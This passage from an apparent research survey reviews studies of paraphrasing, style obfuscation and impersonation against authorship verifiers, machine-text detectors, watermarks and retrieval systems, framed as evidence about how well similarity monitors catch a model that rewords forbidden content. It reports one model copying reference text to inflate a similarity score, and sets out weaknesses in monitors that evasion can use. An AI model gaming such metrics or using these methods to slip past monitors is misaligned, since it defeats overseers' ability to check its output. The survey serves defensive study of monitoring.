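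In these tests, the detector also compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts, so the results show how closely an account's rewrites resemble each other, not whether someone could match them to the author's real writing. A separate test measured that, using news articles and tweets by 500 journalists. The detector compared rewritten texts of one kind with genuine texts of the other, and ranked the right journalist in the top eight only 5% to 8% of the time. But the inference scores were between 15 and 31, so much of the protection may have come from losing the message, although some of the tweets had almost no content to begin with (one said only "haha").

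### GPT-4o as an impersonator

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) ran the fullest test of imitation against forensic methods. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text as that person. The samples came from corporate emails, text messages and tweets. Within each genre, every imitation started from the same source text, so differences in content couldn't explain differences in the forensic methods' scores.

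The four prompting conditions ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. Six verification methods then evaluated the results. Three use statistics on words, characters or grammar (n-gram tracing, the Ranking-Based Impostors method and LambdaG), and three are neural networks (AdHominem, LUAR and STAR).

Zeng and Nini converted each method's score s into a log-likelihood ratio, a standard way of presenting forensic evidence:

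LLR = log [ p(s | same author) / p(s | different authors) ]

A positive value is evidence that the target wrote the text, and a negative value is evidence against it. The great majority of values were negative in all three genres. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations, while AdHominem's scores were close to zero and so favored neither conclusion. Across the methods, the evidence was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets. None of the more elaborate prompts consistently beat the one-sentence request.

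Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On emails, the rejection rate for imitations was higher by a relative 69% with LUAR and 40% with n-gram tracing. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less reliably in every genre, so they occasionally accepted GPT-4o's imitations as genuine.

These relative gains also show that both methods were weak at rejecting genuine emails by other people. A rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, so if LUAR's rate rose by a factor of 1.69, it rejected at most 59% (1/1.69) of those emails. By the same calculation, n-gram tracing rejected at most 71%. LUAR therefore wrongly accepted at least 41% of the emails by other people, and n-gram tracing at least 29%. The methods' success against GPT-4o reflects something unusual about its writing more than an ability to tell individual authors apart.

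Zeng and Nini looked for that unusual feature and found that the imitations were too varied. They used more distinct words than the target's own writing, had higher entropy (their words were less predictable) and were harder to compress. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and n-gram tracing looks for those repetitions. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may have been responding to machine-written text in general. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by making the model's output less varied.

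If the explanation is right, the result would be hard to apply to monitors. A forensic examiner can treat signs of machine writing as evidence that a human didn't write a text, but a monitor can't use those signs to separate an AI assistant's bad replies from its acceptable ones, because both are machine-written.

The experiment simulated an unskilled attacker. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and the researchers did not train it further or give it feedback on how the verifiers scored its attempts. Zeng and Nini expect that attackers who could use such feedback would pose a harder problem.

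### Newer models as impersonators

Gupta and Ishihara repeated the imitation test with six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and a version of Claude Opus. The models tried to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles, and an imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the reviewer's text was below a fixed cutoff. Because of this criterion, the study is the closest of the imitation studies in design to a similarity monitor.

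Most of the models still imitated people poorly. Their texts mostly clustered away from those of the people they were imitating, and each model had its own characteristic words and phrases. This helps explain why hiding an author is easier than imitating one, since a rewrite that drifts towards the model's own style becomes less like the author's.

The researchers checked for overlap and found that Gemini 3 Pro, which had appeared to be the best mimic, reused sentences and phrases from the target's reviews far more than human authors reuse their own. A forensic linguist would call this plagiarism and hardly count it as imitation. It is also a serious warning for anyone using a drift monitor, because copying the reference is an effective way to raise a similarity score, and the model did it without being told to exploit the metric.

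A model may also have learned a person's style from its training data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the intended user at least once for 88 of the 565 (16%). The figure was 45% among the 166 users whom the model rated as familiar and could identify from their real comments, and zero among the 149 for whom neither was true.

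The same model wrote and judged the comments, so a comment could pass if it matched the model's own idea of a user. The model could also choose what to write about, as Brennan's volunteers could.

### When the content identifies the author

Changing style hides an author only if style is what gives them away. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could identify people mainly from what they wrote about. In one experiment, a model summarized the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, including facts such as their careers and interests. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access only the resulting descriptions.

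The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and declined to answer for the rest. It never received the users' own sentences, so rewording them without changing their meaning would have offered little protection. All of the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, which let the researchers check the answers but also made these users easier to identify than most.

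A larger-scale method linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Some of the features it could use describe writing style, so this result doesn't come from content alone.

Desai and colleagues separated topic from the rest of a text more directly. For each of 34 recent research papers, they asked Opus 5.5 which researchers worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author 76% of the time. For peer reviews, the reviewer was identified 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. But a review has content of its own, such as the work it cites. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest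 model they tested, named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own papers and 17% of the others.

They also tested rewriting as a defence, using a stronger model than Khan or Ma had. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice to make its style less identifiable while keeping the content, and Opus 5.5 then tried to name the author without a list of candidates. The table gives the average for the two rewrites.

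| Texts | Named from original | Named from rewrite | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Rewriting made the least difference to research papers, where the topic alone reveals a good deal about who wrote them. It also did little to hide well-known storytellers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, the model named the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues attribute the partial protection to cues in the content that survive a change of style. However, accuracy in naming authors doesn't measure how faithful the rewrites were, and some of the drops in accuracy could reflect lost detail.

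### What a more capable writer could change

The main hiding studies used small models to rewrite the text. Khan and colleagues used models with three or four billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues also used models far less capable than today's best. A stronger model should keep more of the meaning for the same fall in a style score, since most of the visible losses, such as the loss of "stupidity", are ordinary failures of paraphrase. The results are therefore better read as a minimum for how well a model can hide an author while keeping the meaning.

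Detectors improve as well. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, nearly double the figure for Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. An operator who upgrades the detector along with the writing model may therefore lose little detection accuracy. A monitor that uses one encoder and a fixed threshold does not improve, while the models it checks keep getting better at rewording.

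The failures at imitation are a less reliable guide to future models. They seem to happen because models fall back on their own habits and get no feedback, and neither obstacle is permanent. A model could learn to repeat itself as people do, and could adjust its wording if it could observe the monitor's decisions. The 78% success rate in *Masks and Mimicry* suggests that results from simple prompting understate what is possible.

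Greater skill at rewording should help least against a detector that responds to content, because a leaked secret has to stay in the text in some form. But the detectors that exploited content so well were frontier models that, unlike a monitor that computes a single cosine similarity, could read a text and reason about it, sometimes using a web search.

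## Tests of machine-text detectors on rewritten output

Researchers have been rewriting model output to evade detectors of machine-written text since at least 2023. Many of their tests report how close each rewrite stayed to the original as well as how often detectors still flagged it. Detectors are meant to identify a text's origin, whereas similarity monitors check its content, so whether a result also applies to similarity monitors depends on what the detector measures.

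### What the detectors measure

Many detectors use token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Models mostly pick tokens that other models would also rate as likely, while people make more surprising choices. Perplexity summarizes how surprising a text of n tokens is to a model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)]

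Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars, a popular detector, divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. DetectGPT and its faster successor, Fast-DetectGPT, check whether small changes make a text less probable, as they usually do when a model wrote it.

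In the best-known watermarking scheme, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as "green", the model slightly favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7, while a watermarked text might have 140. If a paraphrase replaces half the watermarked text's tokens without regard to colour, about 70 green ones survive and about 50 of the new ones are green by chance. The total of 120 is still almost three standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. Newer watermarks put the signal in the meaning. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that favours text whose embedding points in secret directions. As paraphrasing got heavier, its detectability fell more slowly than that of token-based watermarks. This is possible because a paraphrase usually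 moves an embedding only a little, a property that match monitors also depend on.

Style-based detectors use the same kind of style embedding as authorship verifiers. One of them, StyleDetect, compares a text's style embedding with those of known machine-written examples.

A detector can do the same with the general-purpose embeddings that similarity monitors use. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, built one called SemDetect as a comparison for StyleDetect. It averages the embeddings e of k machine-written examples and scores a new text x by its cosine similarity to that average:

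score(x) = cos(e(x), (1/k) Σ e(xᵢ))

In form, SemDetect is a match monitor whose list consists of machine-written text.

### A single paraphrase in 2023

Krishna and colleagues showed that a single round of paraphrasing could evade the detectors of 2023. They trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER, ran it once on passages by three language models, and set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of human texts. The table shows their results for passages by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The second column gives the share of rewrites that scored above the human level of 0.76 on P-SP.

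| Rewriting | Above the human level | Watermark detected | DetectGPT detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 70.3% |
| About 20% of words | 99.2% | 97.1% | 28.7% |
| About 40% of words | 98.4% | 85.8% | 15.4% |
| About 60% of words | 96.9% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| About 60%, with reordering | 94.3% | 57.2% | 4.6% |

The lightest rewriting reduced DetectGPT's detections by more than half but barely reduced the watermark detector's. Across all three models, 88% to 99% of the paraphrases scored above the human level on P-SP, though P-SP might not detect a reversed fact.

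Several of the detectors missed most machine-written text even before it was paraphrased. OpenAI's classifier caught 21.6% of the unaltered GPT-2 XL passages, and the commercial detector GPTZero caught 13.9%. On text by GPT-3.5, a larger model, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, so the researchers had to raise the rate to 20% to show any effect of paraphrasing. They also used DIPPER's first output each time, without searching for a version that a detector would miss, so a more determined writer could have evaded detection more often.

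### The same examples with two kinds of embedding

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested four detectors against seven ways of evading detection, using short Reddit comments written by language models. Two of the methods trained the model to write text that a detector would rate as human, and the other five used prompts or separate rewriting programs. StyleDetect and SemDetect had the same 100 example texts, which the models wrote before any attack. The table gives AUROCs for separating the models' comments from people's.

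| Evasion strategy | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (models later trained to evade) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| None (text later rewritten) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| OUTFOX, prompting with a detector's verdicts | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
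| DIPPER paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, a style-transfer program | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini paraphrase | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini imitating an author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Average of the seven strategies | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The averages overstate how well evasion worked against the two probability-based detectors. Both detectors were already weak on unaltered comments, and DIPPER and TinyStyler made the text easier for them to detect. Training against Fast-DetectGPT was the clear success, pushing both detectors well below chance.

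SemDetect's result is the most relevant to similarity monitors. It averaged 0.73 under attack, far below StyleDetect, but it had scored only 0.67 and 0.73 without an attack, so evasion doesn't explain its poor performance. The likely reason is that people and models reply to the same kinds of comment, so the content of a reply is weak evidence of who wrote it.

Six of the seven strategies changed SemDetect's AUROC by no more than 0.04, and OUTFOX raised it by 0.18. This is mildly encouraging for match monitors, since it suggests that rewriting a text while keeping its content changes its semantic score little. The evidence is indirect, because SemDetect compares a text with an average of 100 examples on different subjects, while a match monitor usually compares it with each listed item. The result also counts against relying on a semantic score to detect a misbehaving model's habits of style.

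StyleDetect had an advantage because its examples came from the same models whose text it had to detect. When Rivera Soto and colleagues used examples from a different model, its performance fell only slightly in most cases, so current language models seem to share much of what it detects.

### A rewriter that evaded every detector

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter and optimized it both to avoid detection and to match a particular person's style. On single documents, none of nine detectors, three of them based on style, did much better than guessing. The table compares this rewriter with the other rewriting methods on Reddit comments. Similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and the third column gives the highest AUROC among the four detectors above.

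| Method | Similarity (standard deviation) | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini paraphrase | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini imitating an author | 0.87 (0.14) | 0.98 |
| Optimized rewriter | 0.82 (0.15) | close to guessing |
| TinyStyler | 0.77 (0.15) | 0.92 |
| DIPPER | 0.76 (0.16) | 0.89 |

The optimized rewriter's output was closer to the original than DIPPER's or TinyStyler's and much harder to detect, so a better rewriter can improve both similarity and evasion.

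Across Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts, the rewriter's output had an average similarity of 0.85 to the original text. Rivera Soto and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewriter preserves meaning, but the standard deviation was 0.12, so some rewrites must have scored much lower. The rewriter had also used the encoder that produced these scores to choose among its drafts, which probably inflates the average. Nobody calibrated the scale against human paraphrases, although Krishna and colleagues had done this for P-SP.

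The printed examples contain small changes in meaning. One original comment said that balancing room lighting with a screen's calibration "ensures accurate viewing conditions", and the rewrite called this "the only way" to be sure of them. In another, a fan had been waiting months for a concert, and the rewrite said only that they had "been dying" to see the band. Neither change would matter much on Reddit, but a drift monitor should catch a shift in strength like the first one in a safety instruction.

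### Facts lost in commercial rewriting

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, studied "humanizers", commercial tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors will classify it as human. Public leaderboards rate these tools on evasion and embedding similarity. The researchers instead used a program to check whether the rewrites kept the original numbers, dates, names and quotations.

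Each of the 11 tools on one leaderboard in October 2026 changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that didn't need to stay word for word. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, with 10 of the 11 tools at 20% or more. Only AI systems validated the program that checked for these changes, and about one in six of the changes it flagged in an audit may have been false alarms.

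The program also missed some changes. One tool changed advice to rest two or three days before an event to "take it easy the day before", but the program counted the number as kept because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

Tools that evaded detection better tended to lose more details, but the correlation could be due to chance. One tool both evaded detection and kept most details. Commercial detectors gave its output an average probability of 0.77 of being human, and it altered only 3 of 56 numbers and none of 23 names. Careless rewriting therefore better explains the other tools' losses than any need to sacrifice facts, and a more capable model could probably avoid most of them.

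### Pooling documents

The optimized rewriter was less successful at evading detectors when they could pool several documents. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over groups of texts that were either all rewrites or all human-written. About five blog posts were enough to detect the rewriter, but it remained hard to detect with up to 50 Reddit comments.

The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate if the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The gap between the two groups stays the same while the noise shrinks by a factor of √N, so the AUROC for N documents is

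AUROC(N) = Φ(√N × Φ⁻¹(AUROC(1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on one document would reach only 0.61 with five and 0.81 with 50. One that starts at 0.70 would reach 0.88 with five and be almost perfect with 50. A small difference on single documents thus makes a large difference to how many the operator needs, in line with the theorem on sample sizes.

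The differences between sources persisted when Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the test on text from three newer models. They measured performance at false positive rates of up to 1%, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. Given ten documents, the best detector scored 0.98 on blogs, 0.68 on Reddit and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. The researchers attributed the rewriter's weakness on blogs to its training, which used only Reddit text. Blog posts were also nearly twice as long as Reddit comments, so each one gave the detectors more evidence.

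Pooling helps only if the operator knows which texts belong together. Teachers and social media platforms often know this because they keep past essays and posts. In these tests, however, every document in a suspect group was a rewrite, as the theorem also assumes.

### Detectors in 2026

Benchmarks from 2026 show that ordinary rewriting reduces detection less than the 2023 results suggest, at least when a model rewrites its own text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human texts and four small open models. They tested detectors on text the models wrote, the same text after the same model rewrote it, and human text that a model rewrote. The table shows how much each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

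| Detector | Written by a model | Then rewritten by that model | Human text rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

When a model rewrites its own draft, the new text mostly has the same features that made the draft detectable, whereas its rewrite of a human draft keeps enough human features to pass as human-written. The origin of the draft therefore mattered more than the rewriting, although none of the rewriting was intended to evade detection.

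Light rewriting can make machine text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to make ChatGPT answers more informal and varied, and no detector's AUROC fell. The paper's explanation is that the rewriting model adds recognizable patterns. Heavier rewriting moved scores towards the fixed cutoff of 0.5 but not clearly into the human range, so changes in AUROC did not match changes in the detection rate at that cutoff.

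An operator might paraphrase every text before scoring it, since a writer can't control what the paraphraser will produce. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this with Fast-DetectGPT. Detection got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary machine text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that someone had already paraphrased, because the paraphraser overwrote the signal the detector needed.

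Detectors may also recognize something narrower than machine writing in general. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often classified text from base models as human. Base models are language models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers conclude that the detectors respond largely to traces of that later training.

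Models asked directly whether a text is machine-written have had mixed results. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on comments, and it did no better than guessing even on unaltered text. Wang and colleagues had better results with Jev, a model designed to give a probability for each answer to a question. They tested it on US government prose, AI-styled versions of the same passages, and humanized rewrites of those versions. Jev's AUROC was 0.94 before humanizing and 0.86 after, while the other four detectors tested scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on the humanized text. But at a cutoff of 0.5, Jev classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written. In a small pilot on commercial humanizers' output, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did as well as Jev, so its lead may not hold for other kinds of text.

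### Naming the model after rewriting

Some classifiers are used to identify which model wrote a text, for instance to check whether a service has swapped in a cheaper one. This is harder than separating machine text from human text. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that human essays formed a separate cluster in a classifier's internal representation, while many of the clusters for different models overlapped.

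Rewriting affects the two tasks very differently. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a word-based classifier to identify which of seven models had written each text about financial risk, then had other models rewrite the texts.

| Rewriting | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Translation and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Request to make the source harder to identify | 46.9% |
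| Rewrite in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The classifier still told machine text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting, but that test was unusually easy. The machine texts were summaries and the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, so the classifier could have been separating two kinds of document.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the low figures. Its classifiers still identified the right model out of several more than 90% of the time after paraphrase or translation. Sun and colleagues trained them on rewritten text, which probably explains the difference. When Armstrong did the same, accuracy rose above 99%. When one kind of rewriting was left out of training, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7% and fell to 83.4% in the worst case. The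 text still contains evidence of its origin, as it did in the experiments on disguised authors, but a classifier needs examples of similar rewriting to use it.

Armstrong also let a classifier give no answer when its confidence was low. This worked for paraphrases, where it confidently named a wrong model in only 0.3% of cases, but it did so in 41% of cases for the rewrites in the style of filings. A person reviewing only the uncertain cases would therefore have missed many of the errors.

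Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared the kinds of evidence that survive. Their classifiers chose among eight models, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For the "surface removed" tests, they cut words from the start and end and stripped out formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

| Evidence used | Original | Surface removed | Paraphrased | Both |
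|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| General-purpose embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| Vocabulary and grammar statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Layout and structure | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Removing surface features lowered the embedding-based detector's accuracy by 15 points, more than a full paraphrase did, even though those features carry little of a text's meaning. A general-purpose embedding therefore encodes formatting and punctuation along with content, and part of a similarity monitor's score probably reflects them too.

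Attribution accuracy also depended on how much freedom the task allowed. After training on other sets of prompts, the combined classifier identified the right model for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of answers that rewrote a supplied text. A model under a drift monitor often works from a supplied text, so its output would be relatively hard to attribute.

Rewriting can also make classifiers attribute text to a chosen model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, rewrote summaries so that classifiers attributed them to a wrong model 86% of the time and to the targeted wrong model 61% of the time. Hiding the true source was again easier than imitating another model. Imitation succeeded least often when the target was Claude, at 40%, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three models.

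## Systems that match output against stored text

A system that stores particular texts only has to recognize those texts when they are reworded, while a classifier has to learn what a source's writing looks like in general. The storage system therefore resembles a match monitor more closely than a detector of machine writing does, and its test results are better evidence of how well comparing content works after rewriting.

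### Storing and searching past output

The retrieval defence that Krishna and colleagues proposed searches a store of everything a developer's model has written. Software first converts each stored output into an embedding or adds its words to a search index. It then finds the stored output most similar to a new text and reports a match if that similarity is above a threshold T. For a new text x and stored outputs y₁ to y_N with embeddings e, the rule is

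flag x if max cos(e(x), e(yᵢ)) > T

where the maximum runs over all N outputs. In this setting a user rewrites the text after the model has produced it, whereas a model evading a match monitor does the rewriting itself, but the comparison is the same.

The researchers tried searching with P-SP embeddings and with BM25, which adds up the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scores have no fixed scale, so they were used only to find the best match. The software then scored the pair by word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. For example, "The Leeds plant will close for good in March" and "Come March, our Leeds factory shuts permanently" share two words and have 16 in total, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. BM25 could easily find this match from "Leeds" and "March", but the overlap score might still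 fall below the threshold.

### Results with up to 15 million texts

The main comparison used long answers that DIPPER had paraphrased at its heaviest setting. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written answers to the same questions. The table shows how many paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers the system caught.

| Stored texts | Embeddings (P-SP) | Word matching (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
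| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| The same, plus 43,000 other chatbot responses | 84.8% | 97.5% |
| 9,000 answers, pooled from three models | 75.4% | 95.2% |

A watermark detector caught 55.8% of the same paraphrases, and DetectGPT caught 7.6%. The pooled store was the hardest to search, although much smaller than the store of chatbot responses. It held three answers to every question, so a person's answer had more chances to resemble one of them, which probably raised the threshold. A few stored texts on the same subject can make a store harder to search than thousands on other subjects do.

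Word matching with BM25 probably beat embeddings because DIPPER left many names and unusual words in place. These paraphrases were not written to defeat BM25. A model trying to evade it could avoid rare words wherever the message allowed, so BM25's lead over embeddings may not hold against deliberate evasion.

Krishna and colleagues also tested much larger stores of machine-written text, one based on books and one on Wikipedia. As each store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia, again at a false positive rate of 1%. They estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes, which is small enough to store.

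Short texts were a bigger problem. In a store of 2 million texts, BM25 detected under 25% of paraphrases when given only their first 20 words. Detection rose quickly with length and levelled off near 50 words. The rewritten Leeds sentence has only seven words, so a system like this could miss a short leak inside an ordinary reply.

Three English teachers and editors rated how well 60 DIPPER paraphrases preserved meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, where a 4 allowed minor factual differences. Light rewrites got a 4 or 5 in 95% of ratings, and the heaviest rewrites did in 70%. The raters saw no paraphrases with reordered content, although the hardest retrieval tests used them. Some of the rewrites that the system caught had probably already lost part of their meaning.

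### What a lower threshold costs

As with any match monitor, lowering T also causes more false alarms, and how many depends on the size of the store. Suppose that an innocent text has a small probability p of scoring above T against any one stored text, and that these chances are independent. Its probability of matching at least one of N stored texts is

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To keep the false positive rate at 1%, p has to be about 1 in 10,000 for a list of 100 items, 1 in 100 million for a store of 1 million, and 1 in 1.5 billion for a store of 15 million. For the store of 15 million, lowering T enough to make p ten times larger would raise the false positive rate from 1% to almost 10%.

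Krishna and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1% for every store, so the threshold could change as the store grew. With a fixed threshold, the false positive rate rises as the store grows. If an operator chose T to give a 1% rate with 1 million texts and never changed it, the formula gives a rate of about 14% at 15 million. For the same false positive rate, a match monitor with a short list of forbidden items can use a much lower threshold than a system that searches everything a model has written.

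In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because some texts are more likely to be matched than others. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which language models can reproduce from memory. Once a model has done so, the speech is in the store, and the system will flag any text that quotes it. They suggest searching the model's training data as well, since a text that appears in both the store and the training data is probably memorized.

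Someone can also plant a false match. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase a student's own essay. The paraphrase goes into the store, and the system then reports the essay as machine-written, because a match shows that two texts are related but not which came first. This worked every time in their experiments.

### Five rounds of paraphrasing

Retrieval is robust to a single paraphrase. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) repeated the test using DIPPER and GPT-3.5 to rewrite the text, and retrieval did at least as well as their watermark detector.

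Sadasivan and colleagues then ran DIPPER up to five times, feeding each output back in for the next round. They used 1,000 news passages written by a small language model and 1,000 written by people. Retrieval still caught almost all of the machine passages after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five.

Krishna and colleagues had predicted that repeated paraphrasing would move a text too far from its original meaning. If that happened, the result isn't a failure, because a system that matches content should stop reporting a match once the content is gone. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the cause remains unclear. The rewriting may have removed the meaning, or the search may have failed to recognize it in its new form.

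The detection rate is the same under both explanations, but they have opposite implications for a match monitor. If the meaning was lost, R(t), the most meaning that a text can keep while staying below the threshold, may be low. If the meaning survived, R(t) is high and the monitor is easy to evade.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested how well DIPPER's rewrites preserved meaning. Human raters gave 70.2% of first-round rewrites a 4 or 5 for preserving content, and 61.4% of fifth-round rewrites. A language model that answered questions from the rewritten passages was right 97% of the time after one round and 95.5% after five. Both measures fell much less than retrieval accuracy did, which suggests that some of the rewrites that evaded detection kept their meaning.

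The evidence is still too loose to say how many. If about 40% of rewrites escaped and 61.4% kept their meaning, the share that did both could be anywhere between these limits:

lowest: 0.40 + 0.614 − 1 = 0.014

highest: 0.40

So between 1% and 40% of the rewrites could have been successful evasions. This range is only illustrative, because the rated passages came from a different model than the one in the retrieval test. The question-answering test is also lenient, because it used one question per passage and the model may have already known some of the answers.

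The printed examples show that a fluent rewrite can lose the most important fact. In one, doctors operate on a patient's appendix in the original but remove "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" in the rewrite. Most of the passage is otherwise intact, so it might well count as a match on a similarity score, and a hurried rater might give it a 4. Rating only the rewrites that escaped detection, with questions about their key facts, would settle how much meaning survives. Current models could produce much better rewrites for this test than DIPPER did.

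### Stored text inside a longer document

A writer may also surround the stored text with other material. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put pieces of stored output into longer passages, so that stored text made up 10% or 25% of the result. Retrieval did worse than the watermark detector on these passages. At 10%, longer passages could be harder for retrieval to detect than shorter ones, because the new material diluted the similarity to the original.

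A monitor that computes one score for a whole reply could miss a single forbidden sentence in a page of harmless advice, because the sentence barely changes the page's embedding. Comparing the reply piece by piece could fix this, but the pieces are short, and retrieval is weak on short texts. Plagiarism-detection software has to deal with both problems.

### Plagiarism by language model

PAN, which ran the obfuscation contests, revived its plagiarism task in 2025. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) paired scientific papers on similar subjects and replaced paragraphs in one with machine paraphrases of paragraphs from the other, the source paper. Their embedding baselines matched each paragraph to the closest one in the source paper and flagged it if the cosine similarity passed a threshold tuned on training data.

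The scores below are recall, the share of plagiarized text that a system finds, and precision, the share of flagged text that is plagiarized. The last two columns give the same systems' scores on an older PAN dataset.

| Method | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
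| Llama embeddings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The best embedding model missed 17% of the plagiarism, and over half of what it flagged was not plagiarized. The papers in each pair covered similar subjects, so many original paragraphs resembled something in the source. A monitor that protects one confidential document from an assistant working on related material would have the same problem.

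The method based on word sequences missed 95% of the plagiarism because it requires words to reappear in the same order, and a paraphrase breaks nearly all of those sequences. BM25 succeeded in the retrieval experiments because it counts single words wherever they occur, including every name and technical term that the paraphrase keeps.

The drop on the older data is a reason to be cautious about fixed thresholds, but it isn't a clean test of them because the older dataset contains much shorter copied passages and the embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs.

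The scoring counts every generated paragraph as plagiarism of its source without testing whether the meaning survived, even though Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that the smallest of their three models often invented facts. Nearly every system detected more of the plagiarism when the prompt asked for a simple paraphrase than when it asked for more thorough rewriting.

### Finding the sources of a merged paper

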